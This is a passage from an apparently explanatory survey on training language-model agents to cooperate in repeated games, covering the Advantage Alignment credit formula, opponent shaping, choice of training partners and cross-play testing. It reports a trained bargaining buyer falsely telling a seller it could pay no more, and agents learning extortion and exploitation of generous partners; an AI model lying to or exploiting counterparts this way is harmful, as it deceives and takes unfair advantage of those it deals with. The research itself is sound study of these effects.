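Duque and colleagues started from the same assumption and reduced the method to a short formula. They assume that the other player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the player's expected return after that action and β measures how strongly the player favours actions with higher expected returns. With two actions and a β of 1, for example, the other player picks an action 73 per cent of the time if it is worth one point more than the alternative. If the agent's retaliation makes that action worth one point less, the probability falls to 27 per cent.

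The derivation then has four steps:

1. The ordinary policy gradient multiplies the agent's advantage in each round by ∇ log π, the change in the agent's weights that would make its own action more likely. If the other player's choices also depend on the agent's strategy, there is a second term, which multiplies the same advantage by the change in the agent's weights that would make *the other player's* action more likely.
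2. The logarithm of exp(β · Q) is simply β · Q. To make the other player's action more likely, the agent therefore has to raise what that action is worth to the other player. The exact expression includes another term that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, which Duque and colleagues leave out.
3. Once the other player has acted, the agent can change the value of that action only through its own later play. It raises the value by making its later actions more likely when they benefit the other player, and less likely when they harm it.
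4. Each of the agent's actions therefore gets extra credit for its effect on the other player, multiplied by how well the earlier rounds went for the agent.

For example, if round three went well for the agent, it helps the agent when the other player repeats its choice from that round. The agent can encourage this by treating the other player well in rounds four and five, so that the other player also benefits from that choice. If round three went badly, the agent can discourage the choice by leaving the other player worse off for it in later rounds.

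Let Aₜ be the agent's own advantage in round t and Bₜ the other player's advantage in the same round. The training credit for the agent's action is

Cₜ = Aₜ + β · γ · Bₜ · (sum of γᵗ⁻ᵏ · Aₖ over all earlier rounds k).

Multi-agent GRPO uses only the first term, Aₜ. The rest is the alignment term, and its factors are:

- **Bₜ**, which is positive if the round turned out better than average for the other player and negative if it turned out worse.
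- **The sum in brackets**, which records how well the earlier rounds went for the agent. Because γ is below 1, recent rounds count for more.
- **The separate γ**, which discounts by one more round, because the other player's earlier action pays off only later.
- **β**, which sets how much the alignment term counts. In the derivation it describes how the other player chooses, but in practice researchers try several values and keep the one that works.

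How heavily to discount past rounds is also partly a practical choice. For their own small networks, Duque and colleagues summed the past advantages without discounting and divided by the number of rounds so far, because this worked better.

They also proved that the formula is closely related to the older methods. LOQA's shaping term differs only by one scaling factor. LOLA's term also multiplies the two players' advantages together, although the proof for LOLA requires a strong assumption about how the other player's network represents its strategy.

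They also prove that the alignment term vanishes if the players are already in a Nash equilibrium, because every action a player uses is then equally good. This keeps a cooperative equilibrium stable, but it does the same for mutual defection. Two agents that always defect produce identical games in the prisoner's dilemma, so every advantage is zero and the formula leaves their behaviour unchanged. The method therefore has to steer agents towards cooperation while they still vary their play.

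### How the credit rewards and punishes

Suppose γ is 0.9 and β is 0.5. The agent's advantages in the two previous rounds were 1 and then 0.5. In the present round, it took an action that was bad for itself, with an advantage of −1, but good for the other player, with an advantage of 2. The sum over earlier rounds is

0.81 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.26,

and the credit is

−1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.26 ≈ +0.13.

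Multi-agent GRPO would make this action less likely because it left the agent worse off, while Advantage Alignment makes it slightly more likely. If the past advantages had been −1 and −0.5, the alignment term would change sign and the credit would be about −2.13. Advantage Alignment would then discourage the agent, more strongly than GRPO would, from making sacrifices for a partner when their past interactions have gone badly.

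The table shows all four combinations of signs when the action costs the agent the same 1 point. The names are the ones that Duque and colleagues use:

| Earlier rounds for the agent | Effect of the action on the other player | Alignment term | Credit | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good (+1.26)** | Helps (+2) | +1.13 | +0.13 | Cooperative |
| **Good (+1.26)** | Harms (−2) | −1.13 | −2.13 | Empathetic |
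| **Bad (−1.26)** | Helps (+2) | −1.13 | −2.13 | Vengeful |
| **Bad (−1.26)** | Harms (−2) | +1.13 | +0.13 | Spiteful |

The last row shows how an agent can learn to punish. When it retaliates, it loses a point now and the other player loses two, but the credit is still positive. An ordinary learner would retaliate only if doing so won back the lost point later in the same game.

The sum over earlier rounds also makes Advantage Alignment different from training on both players' total points. If that sum were always 1, the credit would be the agent's own advantage plus a fixed share of the other player's, and the agent would learn to help any partner, including a greedy one. Because the sum can turn negative, the agent can also learn to withdraw its help.

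The alignment term sums over earlier rounds, so it is zero in the first round. The agent can therefore learn to open cooperatively only if doing so raises its own return, which requires a partner that already reciprocates to some extent.

One weakness of the formula is that the sum measures how well the agent has done, not whether the other player was responsible. An agent that has just exploited a cooperator also has a good past, so the formula encourages it to treat its victim well in the next round. Tit-for-tat would do the same, because the other player cooperated. However, an agent that has merely been unlucky may learn to punish a partner that did nothing wrong.

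This matters more in a larger group. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the formula for several other players adds up their advantages. It still represents the agent's past as a single number, so if one player treats the agent badly, the formula encourages the agent to harm all of them.

### Changes for language models

Duque and colleagues trained tiny networks on the prisoner's dilemma, which took 50 minutes on one GPU. They estimated each player's advantages with a second network that predicts future returns. Piche and colleagues replaced this second network with their comparison of whole games that start from the same random seed. They made this comparison for both players to get the Aₜ and Bₜ in the formula.

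Trust-and-Split shows why the shared seed is useful. When two honest players share, each gets 100 points with a winning hand and 0 with a losing one. If the hands in each round are independent, luck alone gives a player's ten-round total a standard deviation of about 158 points. Always grabbing from a sharer gains only 25 points over ten rounds, so luck would easily hide the effect of the agent's choices. Games with the same seed have the same hands, so most of the luck cancels out. Luck is especially harmful in Advantage Alignment because it affects both advantages that the alignment term multiplies.

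The formula gives one credit for each turn, but a language model writes a turn one token at a time. Piche and colleagues give every token in the turn the same credit. This is simple, but it cannot show the model which part of a message helped. For each token, training then minimises

−ρ · Cₜ · log π + λ · ρ · D − η · H,

averaged over all the tokens that the agent wrote in a batch of games. Here π is the probability that the model gave to the token. Minimising the first part raises that probability if the credit is positive and lowers it if the credit is negative.

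The factor ρ corrects for slightly out-of-date probabilities, which can arise because a separate copy of the model generates the games. It is the trained model's probability for the token divided by the copy's, capped at 2 so that no single token can dominate an update.

D is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. If r is the original model's probability for a token divided by the trained model's, then D = r − 1 − log r. D is zero when both models give the token the same probability. If training has doubled a token's probability, r is one half and D is about 0.19. The penalty discourages drift from ordinary language as the model is trained to score more points, but its weight λ is only 0.001, and Piche and colleagues do not use the penalty in the prisoner's dilemma.

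H is the entropy of the model's choice, which is high when several tokens are about equally likely. Rewarding it keeps the agent trying both moves. Only the prisoner's dilemma runs use this bonus.

### Settings and cost

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, eight times on each game with different random seeds. In all three games, they used low-rank adapters of rank 32, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and ten rounds per game, and the agent played older copies of itself in about half of its games. The other main settings varied:

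| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment weight β** | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| **Discount γ** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| **Points divided by** | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| **KL weight λ** | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| **Entropy weight η** | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| **Batch size** | 128 | 64 | 64 |

Training with Advantage Alignment takes as long as training with multi-agent GRPO, up to 48 hours on one GPU in Trust-and-Split. Nearly all the time goes into playing the games and updating the model. The alignment term needs only a few multiplications of numbers the training program already has.

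The scale of the points matters because the alignment term multiplies two advantages. Doubling every payoff would double the agent's ordinary advantage but quadruple the alignment term. The effect of a given β therefore depends on that scale, and a developer who moved the method to a new game would have to choose both again.

Piche and colleagues tried β values of 0.5, 1 and 2 and discounts of 0.9 and 0.96. In each game, they kept the smallest β that reliably moved training away from greedy play. If β is too small, the method behaves like multi-agent GRPO. If it is too large, the alignment term outweighs the agent's incentive to earn points. In that case, agents learned to increase the term by doing badly themselves. Once an agent's past advantages are negative, harming the other player earns positive credit, so training can reward play that leaves both players worse off.

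Duque and colleagues saw a different problem with large weights in their seven-player game about picking apples that grow back. With a β of 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate as fast as they could. With a β of 1, each agent guarded a bush and ate from it with some restraint. With a β of 2, agents left enough apples for the bushes to survive and earned the most as a group, but greedy agents could exploit them. Agents trained with a β of 1 did best in tests that included greedy players.

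### Scores in self-play

The table compares the average points per round when trained agents play copies of themselves with the scores for greedy play and for perfect sharing. The prisoner's dilemma figure comes from three runs and the others from eight:

| | Both greedy | Advantage Alignment | Both share | Part of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1 | 2.96 | 3 | 98% |
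| **Split No-Comm** | 82.5 | 109.8 | 127.5 | 61% |
| **Trust-and-Split** | 27.5 | 41.6 | 50 | 63% |

Piche and colleagues describe the Split No-Comm score as about 86 per cent of the maximum. This makes the result look better than it is, because greedy players already get 65 per cent. In both dividing games, the agents achieved about three fifths of what cooperation could have added to the greedy score. These figures are averages over runs that differed widely, and a few runs ended in greedy play.

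In most runs of Trust-and-Split, the agents learned to ask for nearly all ten coins with a winning hand and almost none with a losing one. Agents trained with multi-agent GRPO asked for all ten with either hand.

Self-play scores cannot distinguish reciprocity from unconditional cooperation. The published transcripts provide some evidence that the agents learned to reciprocate, but they include too few games to show how reliably. In one Split No-Comm game, the partner became greedy in round two, and the trained agent responded greedily in rounds three and four, then returned to sharing.

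### What each part contributes

Piche and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and trained three agents for each version:

| Average self-play points per round | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| **Without the alignment term** | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| **Without grouping games by seed** | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |

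Without the alignment term, every run in all three games ended in greedy play, even though the agents still played against older copies of themselves and used the grouped comparison. This is the clearest evidence that the change in credit assignment is what prevents greedy play.

The grouping made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, as expected, because that game has no chance events and all its games can count as one group. In Split No-Comm, the small drop is well within the variation between runs. In Trust-and-Split, the score fell from 41.3 to 27.0 because learning stalled and the agents stayed close to the original model. The agents without the alignment term had a similar score, 27.5, but they had learned to be greedy.

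### Training needs both players' rewards

The training program needs the other player's points to calculate Bₜ. After training, the agent is an ordinary language model that receives only its instructions, its private information and the history of the game, so it can play with an unfamiliar player without access to that player's points.

This is not a problem in self-play, where one program runs both agents and scores both. But developers can't apply the method directly to an agent's dealings with other companies' agents, because those companies will rarely reveal how much a deal was worth to them. A crawler operator, for example, does not know how much its competitors gain from each page they download. Negotiations with people present the same problem. Developers have to train the agent in simulated games instead and hope that the payoffs resemble real ones.

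The developer could try to estimate the other side's payoffs. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that an agent could replace the other player's true action values with its own estimates. That would make the method more widely usable, but if the estimates gave Bₜ the wrong sign, training would reward the agent for hurting good partners and helping bad ones.

Knowing both players' rewards can also make comparisons unfair. Duque and colleagues made the item values public in their negotiation game because they thought Advantage Alignment would otherwise have an unfair edge over an ordinary learner. In Trust-and-Split the hands are private, so by that standard Advantage Alignment has an edge over multi-agent GRPO, whose updates use only the agent's own points. The agents trained on the total of both players' points are a fairer comparison in this respect, because their training used the same information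 as Advantage Alignment. They still failed to protect themselves from greedy partners.

The assumption about how the other player behaves may also be wrong. An opponent that follows a fixed script will not change its play in response to the agent's rewards or punishments, and Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot shape such a player. A copy of the agent in self-play fits the assumption better because it also learns from its own rewards.

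### Letting a program discover the rule

Researchers derived LOLA and its successors by hand. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program to search for a learning rule. In their method, DUOS, the rule is a small neural network. After each match of 20 rounds, the network receives statistics such as how often the other player cooperated in each situation. It then raises or lowers the agent's probability of cooperating in each of five situations: the opening move and the four possible results of the previous round.

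Lee and colleagues trained this network to maximise the agent's own points over series of 100 matches. At first, 40 per cent of the training was against copies of the agent, 40 per cent against ordinary learners and the rest against players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. They later added opponents trained to exploit the rule. Once the network is trained, the agent can keep learning from its own payoffs and the moves it observes. It does not need the other player's rewards, weights or strategy, which removes the main practical limitation of Advantage Alignment.

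In a tournament of nine learning methods on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, DUOS scored the highest average, 2.18 points per round. A version of LOLA came second with 1.96. Two DUOS agents playing each other cooperated in 93.4 per cent of all rounds and in 99.8 per cent by the end.

However, DUOS became exploitative against an ordinary learner. By the end of 50 matches, the learner was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. Over the whole series, DUOS averaged 3.96 points a round and the learner 0.90, less than the learner would have earned by always defecting. DUOS got the learner to cooperate by changing its own strategy from match to match. When Lee and colleagues froze that strategy after the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds.

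The result is similar to Press and Dyson's extortion, and it points to a risk in opponent shaping generally. An agent that maximises its own points while its partner learns may teach the partner to reciprocate, or to give in. Advantage Alignment is also derived from the agent's own return, so it does not guarantee a fair division. Training against copies probably helps, because a copy learns by the same rule and can resist equally well.

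The discovered rule also worked less well in the Coin Game, which is more complicated. DUOS came third of five methods there, and its rule was almost identical to an ordinary policy gradient. Lee and colleagues think this was because they allowed the rule only to rescale the ordinary update. They trained a separate rule for each game, although the one from the prisoner's dilemma also did reasonably well in two other games with two moves per player. None of the experiments used language models.

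Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment out of the tournament because they could not reproduce its original result in the prisoner's dilemma. None of their six training runs produced the strategy similar to tit-for-tat that Duque and colleagues had reported for small networks. They had to rebuild the method because the code for that experiment is not public and the paper does not give the payoffs. They built it on the LOQA code, and LOQA itself passed their check in only one of three runs with its published settings. The failure may therefore come from a missing detail rather than the method.

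It is not direct evidence against Piche and colleagues, who estimate advantages differently, start from models that already cooperate somewhat, and have released their code. However, Duque and two of his co-authors on the original method also worked on the language model experiments, so the main evidence that Advantage Alignment teaches reciprocity comes from closely connected teams.

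## Choosing whom the agent trains against

Training partners also affect what an agent learns, even if the reward and the algorithm stay the same. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent has a reason to learn to cooperate only if some of its partners reciprocate. Researchers have trained agents against copies of themselves, earlier versions of themselves, one fixed model or a pool of varied strategies.

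### Copies of the current agent

In self-play, every game provides training data for two players, and the developer doesn't have to run or pay for a second model. The partner improves along with the agent, so the game never becomes too easy. In some two-player zero-sum games, self-play is guaranteed to reach an optimal strategy, given enough computation. Liao and colleagues note that there is no such guarantee once an agent has to work with people.

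In 2024, Liao and colleagues ran an early test of self-play in language models. They had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself in the negotiation game where players get nothing unless they agree, fine-tuned it on the dialogues that scored above average, and repeated the process up to ten times. The model's average score against itself rose from 0.4 to 5.8 points, when the highest possible average was 7.5. Its average against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9, so it had learned more than how to coordinate with its own copy.

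Most of this improvement came from reaching agreement more often. In games with people, the agreement rate rose from 13.3 to 76.5 per cent. But scores in the games that ended in agreement did not increase with further training. The model had mainly learned to follow the rules and to stop inventing items. Its conversations also became shorter and less varied. In a strictly competitive version of the game, it learned to reach agreements with itself but did no better against GPT-4.

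Later work replaced this filtering with reinforcement learning. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a basic negotiation game, all zero-sum. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the negotiation game with a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Both papers mainly aimed to improve the models' general reasoning, but *MARSHAL* also tested its agents on larger games they had never practised. The agent trained on all three games improved on these larger games by up to 28.7 per cent.

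None of these games is a social dilemma. In social dilemmas, an agent trained by self-play always has a partner about as cooperative as itself, so it gets no practice with greedier or more generous players. Two copies that always cooperate never see a defection, so they can't learn how to respond to one, and two that always defect never find out what cooperation would earn.

### One fixed counterpart

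A developer can instead train the agent against a single fixed model. This removes non-stationarity and prevents two learning agents from adapting to each other's quirks. However, the agent may learn the weaknesses of that one opponent rather than how to play well.

This happened when Yuan and colleagues replaced self-play with fixed expert opponents. The agent trained on tic-tac-toe scored 88.0 in that game on a normalised scale when it moved first, compared with 75.3 for its self-play counterpart. But in Connect Four, also moving first, it scored only 20.4, compared with 30.7 after self-play. The agent trained on poker scored zero in all five other games, including a larger form of poker, which suggests that it could no longer play them.

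The SPIRAL experiments had a similar result. When a model trained against a fixed Gemini model, its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, but its results on other games and reasoning tests levelled off. Training against an opponent that moved at random made performance collapse.

Fixed counterparts have worked better in price bargaining. Liu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind SPIRAL, published a study in April 2026 in which they trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters as a buyer. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and a program blocked any offer below the seller's cost, so that the buyer could not profit from a seller's mistake. After a deal, the buyer's reward is

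(budget − price) ÷ |budget − cost|,

limited to the range from −1 to 1. With a budget of $50 and a seller's cost of $30, for example, a price of $35 earns 15/20 = 0.75. Ending without a deal earns zero. If the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, any possible deal earns −1, so the buyer does better to walk away. The buyer also gets −1 if it offers more than its budget or breaks the required format.

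The buyer's behaviour went through four phases:

| Training iterations | What the buyer did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **0–12** | Made much lower opening offers | It paid less, and its reward rose |
| **12–20** | Opened so low that sellers walked away | Deals became rarer, and the reward levelled off |
| **20–30** | Raised its opening offers slightly | Deals recovered |
| **30–60** | Lowered its opening offers again and negotiated for longer | It paid less while still closing about 90 per cent of possible deals |

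Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion. In their example, an item was listed at $70 and the buyer had a budget of $56. The untrained model opened at $50 and offered its full budget on the second turn. The trained model opened at $10 and bought the item for $30, after falsely telling the seller that it could go no higher. Nothing in the reward discouraged false claims like this.

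Liu and colleagues then tested the buyer on 128 new products, with the training seller, with a stronger seller that it had never met, and with sellers whose instructions told them to beg, insult the buyer or refuse nearly every offer. The table shows average rewards:

| Seller | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training seller** | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| **GPT-5.4** | −0.27 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
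| **Begging** | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| **Insulting** | −0.16 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| **Unyielding** | −0.37 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The buyer had clearly learned more than the habits of one seller. But against GPT-5.4 as the seller, its reward fell by almost half and it closed only 75 per cent of deals, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 91 per cent. The hostile sellers were also less challenging than they sound, because they differed from the training seller in their instructions and could not learn from one negotiation to the next.

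These results do not show that training against a fixed counterpart would work in a social dilemma. Each negotiation ends with a single deal, so the seller has no chance to retaliate. The buyer kept 84 per cent of the gain on average in its deals with the training seller, so a seller who could choose its customers would have good reason to avoid dealing with this buyer again.

In the other bargaining study from April 2026, Bergemann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the fixed opponent and got much weaker results. They first fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate DeepSeek-R1's negotiations with itself. They then trained the models with GRPO against GPT-4.1, as buyers in some negotiations and sellers in others. They tested every version against both GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, which the models had not trained against.

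The two stages worked against each other. The table shows the average share of the available gain that the smaller model captured as a buyer, in negotiations that ended in a deal:

| Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| **o3-mini** | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |

Imitation usually made the models more selective, so they got better prices but closed fewer deals. When selling to GPT-4.1, the larger model closed 97.3 per cent of possible deals before imitation and 49.3 per cent after it. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 99.0 per cent, but the model's share of the gain fell back to about where it had started.

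Overfitting to GPT-4.1 is probably not the main explanation, because the same reversal occurred against o3-mini. Bergemann and colleagues blame their reward, which does not distinguish a sensible refusal from a deal at a loss. When no price suited both sides, the smaller model, selling to o3-mini, still made a deal 4.0 per cent of the time before training, 0.25 per cent after imitation and 6.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues' reward does penalise bad deals, and their buyer got low prices while still closing most deals. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the reward caused the different results, but a developer should probably check the reward before attributing the problem to the partner.

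Bergemann and colleagues nevertheless recommend training next against several models or against earlier versions of the agent. Social dilemmas provide a stronger reason to do so. Researchers also build exploiters by training an agent to earn as much as possible from one fixed partner, so if that partner is too trusting, the agent will probably learn to take advantage of it.

### Earlier versions of the agent

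Training against earlier versions of the agent adds some variety and takes little extra compute. It also addresses a known problem with self-play, where an agent can get better at beating its latest version while getting worse against older ones. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that mostly plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before, but the agent never improves overall.

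Piche and colleagues therefore keep a buffer of saved versions of the agent. In each training game, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of playing a partner drawn from the buffer, and otherwise it plays its current self. A higher proportion of old partners would make training more stable but give the agent less practice against its current level of play.

Their experiments make it possible to separate the effect of the buffer from that of the alignment term, which adds credit for the effect of an action on the other player. The table shows average points per round in self-play. The top row comes from the runs with ordinary multi-agent GRPO, and each of the others from three training runs:

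| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 1.0 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| **Buffer only** | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| **Alignment term only** | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| **Both** | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |

In Split No-Comm, the agents needed both the buffer and the alignment term. Without the buffer, all three runs ended close to the greedy score, even with the alignment term. In Trust-and-Split, the buffer made no difference to the average, and the runs without it were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points compared with 8.1 with it. The small difference in the prisoner's dilemma could be due to chance.

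Piche and colleagues think the buffer helps by keeping the partners varied, which stops training from collapsing onto a single recent way of playing. This fits how the alignment term works, since the term has almost no effect once two copies always play greedily. Older versions that still sometimes share keep the games varied. It is less clear why Trust-and-Split did not need the buffer. Perhaps its conversations already vary the games enough.

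The table contains only self-play scores, so it cannot show whether the buffer makes agents harder to exploit, although robustness was one reason for adding it. To measure that effect, researchers would have to test the agents trained without the buffer against greedy partners too.

### A varied pool of strategies

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues argue that opponent shaping is unnecessary with the right partners. They report that agents rewarded only for their own points learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents were small recurrent networks rather than language models. Such networks process a game round by round and carry memory from one round to the next. Each game lasted 100 rounds. In each round, mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point and mutual defection earned 0. If only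 one player defected, that player gained 2 points and the other lost 1.

Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Game theorists call such strategies memory-one because their moves depend only on the previous round. The agent had to work out from its partner's moves which kind of partner it had.

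Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods. The first was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment. In the second, the network learned to predict how games continue, and the agent used these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible move. It then shifted its choices towards the moves that did better. Both methods led to mutual cooperation, on average over ten random seeds.

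When Weis and colleagues removed the simple strategies, the agents ended up defecting. For the prediction method, they had also changed the pre-training data, so removing the strategies may not have been the only cause. This problem does not affect the A2C result.

More surprisingly, the agents also ended up defecting when they knew who their partner was. At the start of each game, Weis and colleagues gave each agent its partner's probabilities if the partner was a simple strategy, or a label identifying the partner as a learner if it was one. An agent with this information can learn a separate response to each partner, so it no longer needs to adapt during the game. The result suggests that cooperation depends on having to work out who the partner is, not just on meeting varied partners.

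Training against the simple strategies probably does not teach cooperation directly. With these payoffs, cooperating is better only if a defection lowers the partner's probability of cooperating in the next round by more than one half. For a partner that reacts only to the agent's last move, that drop is the difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1, which exceeds one half only one time in eight. This estimate is rough because the strategies in the pool also react to their own last move. But an agent trained only on the pool should mostly learn to defect, except against the few partners that reward cooperation.

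### From extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation between learning agents in three steps, and they tested each step in a separate experiment.

First, an agent trained against many unknown strategies learns to adapt within a game. Its weights stay the same during play, but its memory of earlier rounds changes what it does next. This is called in-context learning. When Weis and colleagues trained an agent only against the simple strategies, it moved quickly towards a best response to whichever one it faced.

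This ability makes the agent vulnerable to extortion, in which one player makes cooperation the other's best response but keeps most of the gain. Weis and colleagues froze the adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to reward the adaptive one just enough to keep it cooperating, while defecting often enough to come out ahead. With the prediction method, the extortioner earned about 0.9 points a round, more than its victim but slightly less than the 1 point each would have earned from steady mutual cooperation. With A2C, it earned about 1.25.

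In the last step, two extortioners train against each other. Because both can also adapt, each responds to the other's pressure by cooperating more during the game. Both then earn more than they would from mutual defection, and training reinforces this cooperation. Pairs trained with the prediction method moved towards cooperation.

The agents' ability to adapt is essential here, because two of the fixed extortioners that Press and Dyson described would never reach cooperation. If each enforced a gain over the mutual-defection payoff three times as large as the other's, both gains would have to be zero.

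When learning agents train with the mixed pool, the simple strategies can keep each agent adaptive, which gives other learners a reason to try extorting it. Mutual extortion can then push both learners towards cooperation. Part-way through training, Weis and colleagues saw agents try to extort each other early in a game and then cooperate more as it went on.

The last step is the least reliable. When Weis and colleagues ran it separately with A2C, the agents first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. A2C agents trained on the full mixture reached cooperation, perhaps because the simple strategies kept them adapting.

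### Whether variety is enough

If this explanation also holds for language models, the developer would not need two things that Advantage Alignment requires: knowledge of the other player's rewards during training and assumptions about how that player learns. Weis and colleagues object that methods like Advantage Alignment make rigid assumptions about the other player, which become inconsistent when both players use the same method. They also point out that large language models already adapt to their context, so training against a varied pool might be enough.

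The best evidence against this comes from the runs in which Piche and colleagues kept the buffer but removed the alignment term. Those agents played against various earlier versions of themselves and were rewarded only for their own points, much like the agents in the mixed pool. All of these runs ended in greedy play, so this kind of variety was clearly not enough to prevent it.

However, a buffer of past selves offers a much narrower range of opponents than a pool of random strategies. The past selves all come from one training run, and as the agent becomes greedier, so do the versions it adds to the buffer. If none of them retaliates strongly, greed is the best response to them all, and the agent has no reason to tell them apart. The random strategies cover the same wide range throughout training. Some reward cooperation but most do not, so the agent earns more if it can work out which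 kind it is facing.

The length of the games may matter too. In a game of 100 rounds, an agent can spend several rounds finding out how its partner reacts and still have most of the game left to use what it learned. In the ten-round games that Piche and colleagues use, this would take up much of the game. Their agents therefore had less to gain from adapting, and less time to influence a partner that adapted.

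Nobody has yet shown the mixed-pool result in a large language model. One practical obstacle is the number of games needed. With the prediction method, Weis and colleagues used 600,000 games for each training run, in addition to 200,000 for pre-training. That is feasible for a tiny network but would take far more compute for a model with billions of parameters. A language model might need far fewer games because it can already adapt, but this is untested.

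A suitable pool is also harder to build for a game with conversation. Five random numbers are enough to define a partner in the prisoner's dilemma, but there is no equally simple way to define a partner that makes promises, lies or changes its mind. A developer could use several language models and vary their instructions, as Liu and colleagues did for their hostile sellers. But models with different manners may still react to greed in much the same way, and differences in how they react matter most for teaching reciprocity.

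A varied pool of training partners can also teach an agent to exploit. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained defected heavily once they recognised a simple strategy that did not play like tit-for-tat. Defecting is a best response to such a strategy, but an owner who wants the agent to deal fairly with generous partners would not want it. DUOS, the learning rule that Lee and colleagues discovered by search, also trained with varied partners and learned to exploit ordinary learners.

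For language models, the evidence therefore favours combining the alignment term with a buffer of the agent's past versions, at least in Split No-Comm. The alternative would be easiest to test in the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers could replace the buffer with random memory-one strategies, remove the alignment term and hide the partner's identity. They could also compare games of 10 and 100 rounds to see whether a language model needs the longer game to learn to cooperate.

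## Testing against unfamiliar partners

An agent may do well only because it has learned its training partners' habits. Researchers therefore test it with held-out partners, which it never played with in training, and compare the scores in a cross-play table.

### Reading a cross-play table

Piche and colleagues tested their Advantage Alignment agents in Split No-Comm against two scripted partners. One always shares each kind of item according to who values it more, and the other always asks for everything. The table gives average points per round, with the row player's score first:

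| | Advantage Alignment | Always shares | Always grabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advantage Alignment** | 109.8, 109.8 | 134.0, 102.7 | 82.0, 86.5 |
| **Always shares** | 102.7, 134.0 | 127.5, 127.5 | 68.3, 141.7 |
| **Always grabs** | 86.5, 82.0 | 141.7, 68.3 | 82.5, 82.5 |

The top row shows how the trained agents do with each partner. Against grabbers they earn 82.0 points, close to the maximum possible of 82.5. An agent that shared in the first round and grabbed in the other nine would average 81.1 points, while the grabber would average 88.4.

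The first column shows what each kind of player earns against the trained agents. A player that shares earns 102.7 points, while one that grabs earns only 86.5, so a partner does better by cooperating.

The trained agents take advantage of generous partners, however. Fair sharing would give each side 127.5 points, but the agents earn 6.5 more than that and their partners earn 24.8 less.

Trust-and-Split involves conversation, so Piche and colleagues could not script the partners. They used agents trained with multi-agent GRPO instead, some rewarded for both players' total points and others only for their own:

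| | Advantage Alignment | Trained on the total | Trained on own points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advantage Alignment** | 41.6, 41.6 | 44.9, 37.1 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| **Trained on the total** | 37.1, 44.9 | 49.9, 49.9 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| **Trained on own points** | 30.0, 26.2 | 50.6, 17.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lose little to greedy partners, earn more than generous ones, and make cooperation the better choice for a partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperate with cooperators and lose to a partner that always defects only in the opening round.

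Whether taking advantage of generous partners is a fault depends on the goal, since targeted optimality would require even more of it.

The averages also combine training runs with different outcomes. In each dividing game, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two agents treated generous partners as the greedy agents in the tables did, the other six would have averaged about 131 points to the sharer's 114 in Split No-Comm, and both players would have averaged about 43 in Trust-and-Split. On this estimate, the successful agents gained a modest advantage in the first game and none in the second. Separate results for each run would show whether the estimate is right.

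### What the table leaves out

Piche and colleagues always paired learned agents by random seed, so the agent from run 3 played only the partner from run 3. An Advantage Alignment agent's score "with itself" therefore comes from games against a copy of itself. The table includes none of the 28 pairs that eight different agents could form.

Testing against unfamiliar partners matters because copies can share conventions that other agents lack. For example, two copies may phrase their messages in the same unusual way, or both treat a small overclaim as acceptable rather than as a defection. Agents from different companies would have no such shared history. Testing all 28 pairs would require no further training.

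Adding pairings would also help more than adding games per pairing. Each figure for learned agents averages 256 games from each of eight runs. When two honest players share in Trust-and-Split, luck with the hands gives a 256-game average a standard deviation of about 1 point. The self-play scores of the eight runs have a standard deviation of 8.5 points, so most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the agents.

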